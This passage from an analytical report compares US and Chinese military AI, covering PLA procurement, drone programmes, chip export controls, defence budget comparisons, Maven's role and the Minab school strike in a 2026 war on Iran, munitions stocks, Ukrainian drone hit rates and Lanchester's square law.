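Military-civil fusion therefore seems to have widened the PLA's choice of suppliers for small software projects without displacing the state firms from larger ones. McFaul and colleagues do not credit the policy itself for this change. China's technology industry grew greatly over the same period, and some of these companies would probably have sold to the military anyway. "No declared state ownership" is also a loose test of whether a company is civilian. The notices that list prices total only $535.5 million over two years, a small part of Chinese military spending.

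A few newcomers have moved beyond software. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former designer of state-built fighters, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. But Tengden's success was not purely private, because two regional governments had invested heavily in the company.

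### Hardware on display, in tests and in service

At the Beijing military parade of September 2025, uncrewed systems attracted more attention than the tanks. The Decoder lists ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed jets. Chinese officials said beforehand that all the equipment on parade was already in active service. That may be true, but the parade did not show how many of each system the PLA has, so the table classifies parade equipment only as displayed.

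| System | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed combat jets to accompany crewed fighters | Displayed | September 2025 parade |
| Uncrewed undersea vehicles | Displayed | September 2025 parade |
| *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with a catapult that can launch drones | Tested | Sea trials from November 2025 |
| Jiu Tian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones in flight | Tested | First flight in December 2025 |
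| Swarm of more than 200 drones with one operator | Tested, according to the PLA | State television, January 2026 |
| TB-001 combat drone | In service | Reconnaissance flights around Japan and Taiwan |

The *Sichuan*, a ship, and the Jiu Tian, an aircraft, are both sometimes called drone carriers. Either may have come closer to service since its first trials.

The claim about the swarm spread widely in January 2026, but all the reports depend on the PLA's description of its own test. Asia Society (2026) traces the claim to a 20 January report by the state broadcaster CCTV about a test by NUDT, which belongs to the PLA. According to DroneXL (2026), the South China Morning Post and the Indian broadcaster NDTV were the first to report it internationally. Many other reports followed, including Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026).

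The test used fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Tom's Hardware reported that one vehicle can launch 48 at once, so a simultaneous launch of more than 200 would need at least five vehicles. The drones reportedly communicate with one another, divide up reconnaissance and strike tasks, and keep cooperating if they lose contact with the operator.

The number of drones is a poor measure of how advanced the swarm is. Entertainment companies fly thousands at once from one computer by setting every flight path in advance. Coping with jamming and losses is the difficult part, as it is for the Pentagon's mixed groups of drones. A television report is not enough to establish that the swarm can do this.

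CETC has made a similar claim for a system that lets one person control 96 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC engineers as saying, again on Chinese state television, that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". The institute finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies have claimed comparable advances. The technology is therefore plausible, but still some way from being ready for a unit to use in a war.

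### Chips and AI models

The best processors for AI come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but the PLA has kept trying to get them.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 processors to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought supercomputer time and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia processors. Bloomberg, as cited by Сизов, reported that at least seven university laboratories with military ties had also sought Nvidia's advanced chips.

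WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them specify a processor model, and 177 list the A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2022. The largest contract was for a National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) computing cluster costing about $55 million.

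According to WireScreen, the controls caused failed tenders and shortages and pushed buyers towards shell companies, but did not cut off supply. Some units rented computing time in Chinese data centres, so customs officers had no shipment to stop. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits from interest in hidden supply networks. It also counts records rather than chips delivered.

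Nvidia responds that the quantities are trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo said advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, Tom's Hardware reported. That is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is training a leading model on smuggled hardware, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A handful of H100s can run either of the models involved in the May 2025 request, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

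The PLA does not need to train leading models because Chinese companies already do. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, publish many of their models for anyone to download and run on their own computers. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for DeepSeek software to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect such models to a training ground for cyberattacks.

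Open models also spare the PLA the problem the Pentagon had with Anthropic, because a company cannot withdraw or alter a model the military has already downloaded.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls still matter, because DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and anything that slows DeepSeek eventually slows the PLA. This argument holds as long as Chinese developers depend on those chips. That dependence may be weakening, since the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei processors. The United States has also loosened its restrictions, opening a way in December 2025 to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip.

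### Whether the PLA is ready to fight

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and performed poorly. According to *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力* (吳, 2026), PLA Daily has since 2018 used the phrase "peace disease" for the effects of this long peace.

*Peace Disease*, a CSIS study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), examines how much this would matter in a war. It draws on written sources and interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, many of whom had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. The study concludes that the PLA has improved almost across the board but could face serious wartime problems with command, logistics far from China, submarine warfare, cooperation between the services, corruption, and "dynamic targeting" (quickly finding and hitting targets that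 nobody had planned for).

The PLA has requested AI that would address several of these weaknesses, including software that recognises submarines from sonar and software that fuses sensor data to track moving targets. This match makes CSET's reading of the procurement notices more convincing, even without counts, and suggests that the PLA has not yet solved these problems.

AI may be harder to apply to the PLA's training. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) summarises the study's evidence that exercises are often scripted or too easy and that units falsify training. Chinese studies have dismissed some pilot training as "nanny-style". The November article in PLA Daily lists training and exercises among the main sources of data for improving military AI. A model trained on staged exercises and false records could perform badly in a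 war even if it did well in the next exercise.

Command is another difficulty. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which strengthens party control but could slow decisions in combat. Xi's purges have also removed experienced officers, including members of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest command body. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Xi had taken sole operational control of the army while its leaders were under investigation.

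The official reasons for the purges include corruption, disloyalty to the party's command system and damage to the PLA's ability to fight (Tirk 2026, *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*). Removing corrupt officers could improve the PLA in time, but CSIS analysts think that for now it has left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on decisions from above. Such officers may welcome software that recommends a plan, but they seem poorly suited to the future PLA Daily describes, in which small units act on their own under general rules.

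*Peace Disease* acknowledges that its focus on the PLA's weaknesses is a limitation. Its authors chose that focus because they thought other studies concentrated on strengths. Their interviewees also come mostly from militaries that might have to fight the PLA, and they saw it in peacetime, when it may not have shown everything it could do.

Plenty of evidence also suggests that China is preparing to fight. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) cites civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. These preparations are expensive and specific, and would make little sense for a military that did not expect to fight. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, discussed in *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), found continued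 progress towards Xi's 2027 goals and the ability to fight over Taiwan, despite the purges.

The PLA can also learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts identify new drone tactics in Ukraine and how the PLA turns them into training, purchases and changes to its units. Such study is useful for choosing equipment, but probably less useful for learning how officers behave when their communications fail and their first plan goes wrong.

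Even large deployments are hard to interpret. Chinese military activity in the Western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026. *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang 2026) concludes that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. If so, it showed that the PLA can keep many forces active at once, but not that it can direct them together in a battle.

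The United States has more recent combat experience, but against insurgents and smaller powers such as Iraq and Iran. It has not tested its own AI targeting software against an enemy with China's capacity to jam, hack and shoot back.

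## How far the two countries' spending can be compared

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in 2027, and the best-known estimate of Chinese military AI spending is $1.6 billion a year. The 37-fold difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of relative spending. The American figure is a request, largely for data centres, that Congress has mostly not granted, and the Chinese figure is a 2021 estimate that researchers built from public purchase records.

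### From request to payment

American defence money goes through five stages. The Pentagon requests it, one law authorises the programme, another appropriates the money, the Pentagon commits it by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work is done. The last stages can take years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, the Pentagon began the 2026 fiscal year with $382.4 billion in appropriated money that it had not yet committed. That is more than most estimates of China's total military spending in 2025. The money was not necessarily idle, since Congress often appropriates money in advance for ships that take years to build.

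Most of the 2027 money for AI and drones is still at the first stage. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* found in August that the House and Senate budget plans allowed $60 billion in reconciliation funding for defence, against the $350 billion requested. Even if all $60 billion went to AI and drones, it would cover less than three-fifths of the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon wanted for them through reconciliation. A stopgap law keeps the government running until 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*), but under such a law the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or raise production rates.

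The figure for the computing system depends heavily on which budget stage is compared. The 2027 request is $46 billion, but Defence Blog, a military news site, found no money for the system in 2025 or 2026. A comparison of what each country provided in 2026 would therefore count it as zero instead of the $46 billion reported in headlines.

Separating research from purchases does not help much either. Only $4.2 billion of the computing request is in the Pentagon's procurement account, so counting only purchases would miss most of a very large building project. The distinction works better for a missile, which engineers design and a factory then produces, than for software that its makers keep rewriting after delivery.

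### Five totals from one request

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, breaks down the $58.5 billion. Besides the computing system, it lists $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office systems, $2.2 billion for research, and $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which helps different services attack the same targets. The breakdown leaves about $1.2 billion unexplained.

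Including drones raises the total further. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, a total of $74.2 billion. Greenberg Traurig gives $54 billion for what appears to be the same category, mainly because it counts only $39.2 billion of Drone Dominance, the amount left after subtracting the $14.4 billion for defence against drones.

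| What the total includes | $ billion requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| AI and joint command systems, without the computing system | 12.5 |
| AI and joint command systems | 58.5 |
| The same, plus drones | 112.5 |
| The same, plus drones and counter-drone defences | 132.7 |

The two largest totals may count some software twice. They also include whole aircraft, such as the MQ-25, an uncrewed Navy tanker that refuels other planes in the air, for which the Pentagon requested $1.75 billion. Most of that money would go to the aircraft and its development even if the software were much simpler. But leaving out the airframes would also be odd, because targeting software is of little use as a weapon without something to carry a warhead. The $12.5 billion figure is probably the most useful for comparing military AI, and the $112.5 billion figure for comparing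 forces, provided the Chinese figure covers the same things.

Private money complicates all of these totals because it funds research that both militaries can use but that appears in no defence budget. The Pentagon's July 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million, according to The Cipher Brief, a small part of what investors had put into the company. A PLA unit that downloads a DeepSeek model may pay nothing for it.

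### The official budgets

In March 2026 China announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), up 7% on the year before, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). The American budget for 2026 was $858.9 billion in regular funding, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) adds about $152 billion in reconciliation money, for a total of just over $1 trillion. The Pentagon has until 2029 to commit the reconciliation money, so counting it all in 2026 probably overstates that year's budget. The American budget is about 3.1 times the Chinese one without the reconciliation money and 3.7 times with it.

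China almost certainly spends more on its military than it announces. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists some of the omissions, including part of military research, parts of the space programme and the running costs of some provincial bases. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the PLA, has a separate budget. But China's defence budget also covers disaster relief and perks for retired senior officers, which many countries pay for from other budgets. The Pentagon's budget also leaves out some American defence spending, such as nuclear warheads, which the Department of Energy pays for.

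Outside estimates of China's military spending in 2025 are fairly close together. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and military spending, put the total at $336 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put it at $341 billion. The official budget was about $246 billion. The Pentagon said in 2025 that true spending might be 32% to 63% above the official figure, which for the 2026 budget would mean $365 billion to $451 billion. Its upper estimate was four times the announced budget in 2002 and about twice the announced budget in its 2024 report.

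SIPRI estimates that American military spending was 2.8 times China's in 2025, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. Much of the change came from a sharp drop in American military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as American military spending. That aid bought weapons for Ukraine, so the drop is weak evidence of a change in the balance in the Pacific.

### What a yuan buys

Market exchange rates can understate Chinese spending because many things cost less in China. The usual correction, purchasing power parity, converts currencies at the rate that would make the same goods cost the same in both countries. But the right rate depends on which goods are compared.

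Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, use World Bank price surveys to show how much the choice of exchange rate matters. In 2017, 6.8 million yuan was worth $1 million on the currency markets. At average prices across the whole Chinese economy, it bought what $1.6 million would buy in the United States. Spent on machinery and equipment, it bought only about $730,000 worth, because China relied on imported components and machine tools and often had to pay to develop technology that other countries already had. Soldiers cost much less in China, where the equivalent of a junior American sergeant earns about $1,014 a month, compared with about $2,730 in the United States.

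Some American politicians have claimed that China spends $700 billion a year on its military. Fravel and colleagues argue that estimates this large come from converting the whole budget, including advanced equipment, at a favourable rate, and from adding China's hidden spending but not the American equivalent. They use separate rates for people, operations and equipment, count items such as veterans' benefits on both sides, and estimate that in 2024 China spent $471 billion and the United States about $1.3 trillion. On these estimates, China spends 36% as much as the United States, close to the 35% in SIPRI's 2025 figures at market rates. The match is partly luck, since the two comparisons cover different years and items, but it makes claims of near-equal spending hard to believe.

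Neither method is much use for comparing spending on AI-enabled weapons. The equipment rate is an average from 2017, and China's civilian drone industry can probably build a small attack drone for much less than an American company can. But a restricted Nvidia processor is likely to cost the PLA more than it costs the Pentagon.

### Estimates of Chinese military AI spending

China reports its military spending to the United Nations in three broad categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment made up 42.4% of the reported spending in 2024. The categories do not show AI spending separately, so researchers have had to work from purchase records.

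The $1.6 billion figure comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, which Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy wrote for CSET in 2021. They gathered more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. From these they estimated that the PLA was spending "more than" $1.6 billion a year on such systems. Public records leave out classified purchases, and anyone who scales up from them has to assume that the unpublished contracts resemble the published ones. The estimate also predates the current generation of language models and most of the PLA requests described above.

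CSET's later study of contract awards, by McFaul and colleagues, found $535.5 million in priced notices over 2023 and 2024, or about $268 million a year. This figure is a sum of published prices, with no estimate of the rest, so the five-sixths drop from the earlier estimate does not show that Chinese spending fell. Neither number is a reliable guide to what the PLA spends on AI now, so the ratio between American and Chinese military AI spending is unknown.

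### Factories and shipyards

China clearly leads in making small drones. By the usual estimates, the Shenzhen company DJI alone has 70% or more of the world market for civilian drones. Samuel Bresnick of CSET told the South China Morning Post, in an article The Star published as *The AI race*, that China can make much more military equipment than the United States, and make it quickly. A camera drone is not a weapon that can survive jamming, and nobody outside China knows how fast its factories could switch to making one. Still, Ukraine has shown that civilian parts and small workshops can supply an army with huge numbers of attack drones. China's lead therefore looks fairly secure for cheap drones, but much less so for uncrewed jets.

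China's lead in batteries is even firmer. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide, and most small drones run on batteries. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals in the magnets of drone motors. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* calls American dependence on "a single adversarial nation" for critical materials "untenable" and requests $48.8 billion to reduce it. Nearly all of that money is in the reconciliation request too. China's recent export restrictions show that this dependence is a real weakness, although the department also has reason to stress its weaknesses when asking for money.

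US Navy intelligence estimated in a 2023 slide that China's shipbuilding capacity was about 230 times America's by tonnage. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, and American yards build excellent nuclear submarines, so the ratio is a very poor measure of naval power. It is a better guide to which country could replace lost ships or build simple uncrewed vessels by the hundred. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $65.8 billion for 34 ships, and $427 million for three medium uncrewed vessels and work on their payloads. Spending on that scale can expand shipyards, but training the welders takes years.

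### Computing power and AI models

The United States leads in computing power, which matters most for training new models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing power in its survey of AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's machines, and most of those it covered belonged to companies, so it does not show how much computing either military can use. The Pentagon's own system is still mostly a plan.

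American companies also have the best models, though not by much. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the leading American ones by three to seven months. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China has unpublished models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American companies test models internally before releasing them, and those models help the Pentagon only if it gets access.

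The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months has almost no military significance, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This argument is convincing for a program that sorts drone video, where an older model may be good enough, but less convincing for cyber operations, where a new model might find a way into a network that a model from a few months earlier missed.

### Speed of adoption

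If models matter less than what armed forces do with them, the speed of adoption could decide who benefits, but the evidence on adoption is the thinnest. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for the military "tomorrow", while the United States would first have to pass a law. The PLA's many small contracts suggest that it has easy access to those companies, though mostly for experiments. The Cipher Brief article also notes that the United States ranks only 24th in the world for civilian use of AI, but this is weak evidence of how quickly its military is adopting the technology.

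The stronger evidence favours the United States, at least in software. Thousands of American staff have worked with Maven, and forces have used it in a war, whereas no comparable Chinese system is publicly known to have been used in combat. The American lead is uncertain, because a Chinese equivalent could be in wide use without outsiders knowing. Neither country has a strong public record in drones. Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, and the PLA's swarm has appeared mainly on television.

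Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution sees opposite problems in how China and the United States develop military AI. Chinese developers design each part to fit into a larger whole, which helps integration but may keep them from discovering other uses for it. American developers build useful tools separately and then struggle to connect them. Sisson thinks both countries are having trouble getting the value they want from the technology.

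### Whether either country is ahead

Sisson also doubts that anyone is really confident of an American lead in military AI specifically. That seems right, because "ahead" has a clear meaning only for a specific task. The United States is probably better placed to coordinate hundreds of strikes in the first days of a war, using software its staff already know, while China is probably better placed to replace a hundred thousand small drones six months later. There is no common measure for comparing a three-month lead in language models with a battery factory, so counting the categories each country wins would not show which is ahead overall.

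Each country's lead also depends partly on its rival. American drone makers need Chinese battery cells and magnets, or substitutes that are still scarce, and Chinese AI developers have relied on American-designed processors. Either country could weaken the other's programme by cutting off supplies, and both have started to.

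## Whether AI weapons change the conventional balance

If the United States and China go to war, it will most likely be over Taiwan, and some officials on each side hope that AI weapons would give them an edge. The argument that they would has three premises:

1. AI lets a force find and strike more targets per day.
2. Cheap autonomous weapons let it replace its losses.
3. Together, these gains can outweigh an opponent's ships, aircraft and experience.

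Recent wars support the first premise fairly well and the second in part. There is much less evidence for the third.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the software to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

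The tenfold figure is probably too high as a measure of targets struck. When the main air assault on Iraq began in March 2003, General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American-led forces would hit several hundred targets within hours. But they did it with a much larger staff, so Maven may well save labour.

The first day was also an easy test of AI's ability to find targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Planners choose fixed sites, such as bases, in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. A large share of the opening targets were probably fixed sites, so Maven may have mainly sorted a long list of targets and matched them to aircraft and missiles.

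American forces slowed their strikes after the first day. They hit about 13,000 targets in the 38 days before an April ceasefire, or roughly 340 a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Meanwhile, Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. At its peak, the software processed about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. If staff could process more targets but strikes did not increase, the limit was probably something else, such as aircraft, weapons or a lack of targets worth hitting. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed, so outsiders can't separate its contribution from that of the pilots and planners.

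By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly warned Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how little the campaign had settled. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but his son replaced him, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

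### The Minab school strike

One of the thousand targets on the first day was a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, most of them children. O'Connor puts the number of children killed at 120, and Torpey (2026) puts it at 123 or more in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

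Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. American databases listed the compound as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. But satellite pictures suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next door by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. In 2026 staff loaded the old entry into Maven along with other candidate targets, and the compound came out as a recommended target for the first day.

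Some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. They also had little time to check the records, because the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and their leaders wanted an overwhelming opening attack. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

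A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Semafor's sources also blame people rather than AI. That is fair about the error's origin, since the database entry was wrong long before Maven used it. But the officials' complaint was about overreliance, which can happen even when software works as designed. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though it might not have caught the error at Minab.

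The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump had blamed Iran in March and later said that it might never be possible to say what happened.

Militaries struck civilians by mistake before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster. The number of targets struck per day is therefore a poor measure of useful damage when assessing the military balance. A faster system also needs more people to keep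 its records current, and it is harder to add those people than to add software licences.

### Missiles and interceptors

The campaign used up weapons much faster than American factories could replace them. The most serious shortage was of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. The Army's main interceptors are Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes and longer ranges than Patriot.

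| Weapon | Use in the war and remaining stock | When stocks should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 759 to 827 left in July, about a third of the pre-war stock | 2029 or later |
| THAAD interceptor | 234 to 278 left in July, down from 452 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | More than 1,000 fired by April | Late 2030 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 naval interceptors | About a third of the stock used | Early 2029 |
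| JASSM air-launched cruise missile | About 1,100 fired by April | Within about a year |

The July stocks are CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). CSIS's *Last Rounds?* gives the firing totals, and its *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives the share of naval interceptors used. The recovery dates are projections that Park made in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* after the April ceasefire, and fighting has since resumed. Actual stocks are classified, and the estimates change. In April, CSIS had put the pre-war THAAD stock at only 360.

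These shortages did not stop the war. American forces destroyed enough Iranian air defences to fly closer, then switched to short-range guided bombs. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, compared with $2.6 million for a JASSM with a payload of the same weight. In August an official told ABC News that key stocks were very low (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026), but analysts thought the United States could still escalate to a full-scale war with Iran. The United States could not count on switching to short-range bombs against China, whose air defences are much stronger.

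The war is only partly to blame for the shortage of missile-defence weapons. Before the war began, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. The United States had been buying too few of these weapons for years, and about half of each year's new Patriots go to allies.

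Iran benefited more from cheap weapons than the United States did. It launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83% and missile launches by 90%, probably in part because American and Israeli strikes had hit launchers and crews. But the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, Fox News reported.

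The United States had its own cheap long-range drone, LUCAS, which it copied from Iran's Shahed-136. LUCAS costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles, but the United States had too few to match Iran's salvos. The military also lacked cheap interceptors, so pilots sometimes shot down drones with air-to-air missiles costing about $1 million each. Iran's experience supports the idea that cheap weapons help a force keep fighting after heavy losses. But it provides little evidence about AI, since the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

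### Hit rates under jamming in Ukraine

AI makes more difference to small attack drones, because terminal guidance can steer them through the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

The most quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a crew could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures are based largely on what people in Ukraine's military and drone industry told her, not on a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high ones.

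Other figures for ordinary drones suggest that the gain from AI guidance varies. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 20–40% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones reached their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew such drones in Ukraine, recorded hits on 43% of sorties. If guidance raised every crew's hit rate to 75%, a crew starting at 15% would hit five times as often, and Jajcay's crew about 1.7 times as often.

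AI guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link several miles from the target, or one whose battery or detonator fails. Both armies also now fly a much simpler alternative, drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them and that jammers can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but it needs no AI.

Drones have changed how the war in Ukraine is fought. Watling and Reynolds estimated that they accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024. But Watling and Reynolds also reported that drones worked best with artillery, which forces vehicles to stop and keeps soldiers from shooting the drones down. Neither side has achieved a decisive breakthrough with drones. Each has copied the other's designs within months, and the United States and China are likely to do the same.

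### Lanchester's square law

How much quality does it take to make up for numbers? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester offered an answer in articles that became *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose two forces have *A* and *B* units left. Each unit of the first force destroys enemy units at a rate *a*, and each unit of the second does so at a rate *b*. Every unit can aim at any enemy unit and moves on to another once it has destroyed its target. Then the losses over time are:

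d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The equations mean that each force loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the two forces are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers.

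If 100 units fight 300, the squares of their sizes are 10,000 and 90,000, so each unit of the smaller force must be nine times as effective for an even fight. The factor is nine rather than three because the larger force has three times as many shooters and also spreads the incoming fire over three times as many units. If the units are equally effective, the larger force destroys all 100 of its enemies and loses about 17 of its own.

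This result depends on the 300 arriving together. If they arrive in three separate waves of 100, the smaller force needs to be only three times as effective. Its strength is then 3 × 10,000, or 30,000, and each wave uses up 10,000. The defender of an island therefore wants to fight an invasion fleet one part at a time, and the commander of a drone swarm wants all the drones to arrive at once.

The law is unreliable when its assumptions don't hold. If both sides fire blindly into an area, the larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match it. Hills, narrow beaches or poor communications can keep most of a large force out of the fight. Commanders also retreat, hide and bring in reinforcements. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) fitted several versions of the equations to daily losses in the Second World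 War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and none matched the data well.

Lanchester's square law is an especially poor guide to one-way drones. It assumes that units keep shooting until they are destroyed, whereas an attack drone is used up in one attack and destroys at most one target. A force with 100 drones and a 60% hit rate can expect 60 hits, the same as a force with 300 drones and a 20% hit rate. Tripling the hit rate therefore makes up for a three-to-one disadvantage in numbers, which favours the side with better software and fewer factories. The exception is when a defence can engage only a limited number of targets at once, because a larger salvo then gets a bigger share of its drones through.

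### How the balance changes as both sides build more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that whether a weapon favours attack or defence can depend on how much of it there is. In some contests, growing investment by both sides in the same technology helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

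When both sides in a conflict add forces, the growth can help the attacker at first and the defender later. If two countries have a few thousand soldiers each on a long border, the defender cannot guard all of it, and adding soldiers to both sides gives the attacker more chances to get through the gaps. With millions of soldiers, the defender can cover the whole border, and further growth on both sides mostly strengthens the defense. The same can happen in cybersecurity, where better tools for finding software flaws help attackers until defenders can find and fix nearly all of the flaws first.

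In a hypothetical case, a port has ten approaches, and one gun can close each. The attacker sends groups of drones down different approaches without knowing which ones have guns. As the two sides add equal numbers of guns and groups, the average number of groups that get through first rises and then falls. It is 0.9 with one gun and one group, 2.5 with five of each, 1.6 with eight of each, and zero with ten of each.

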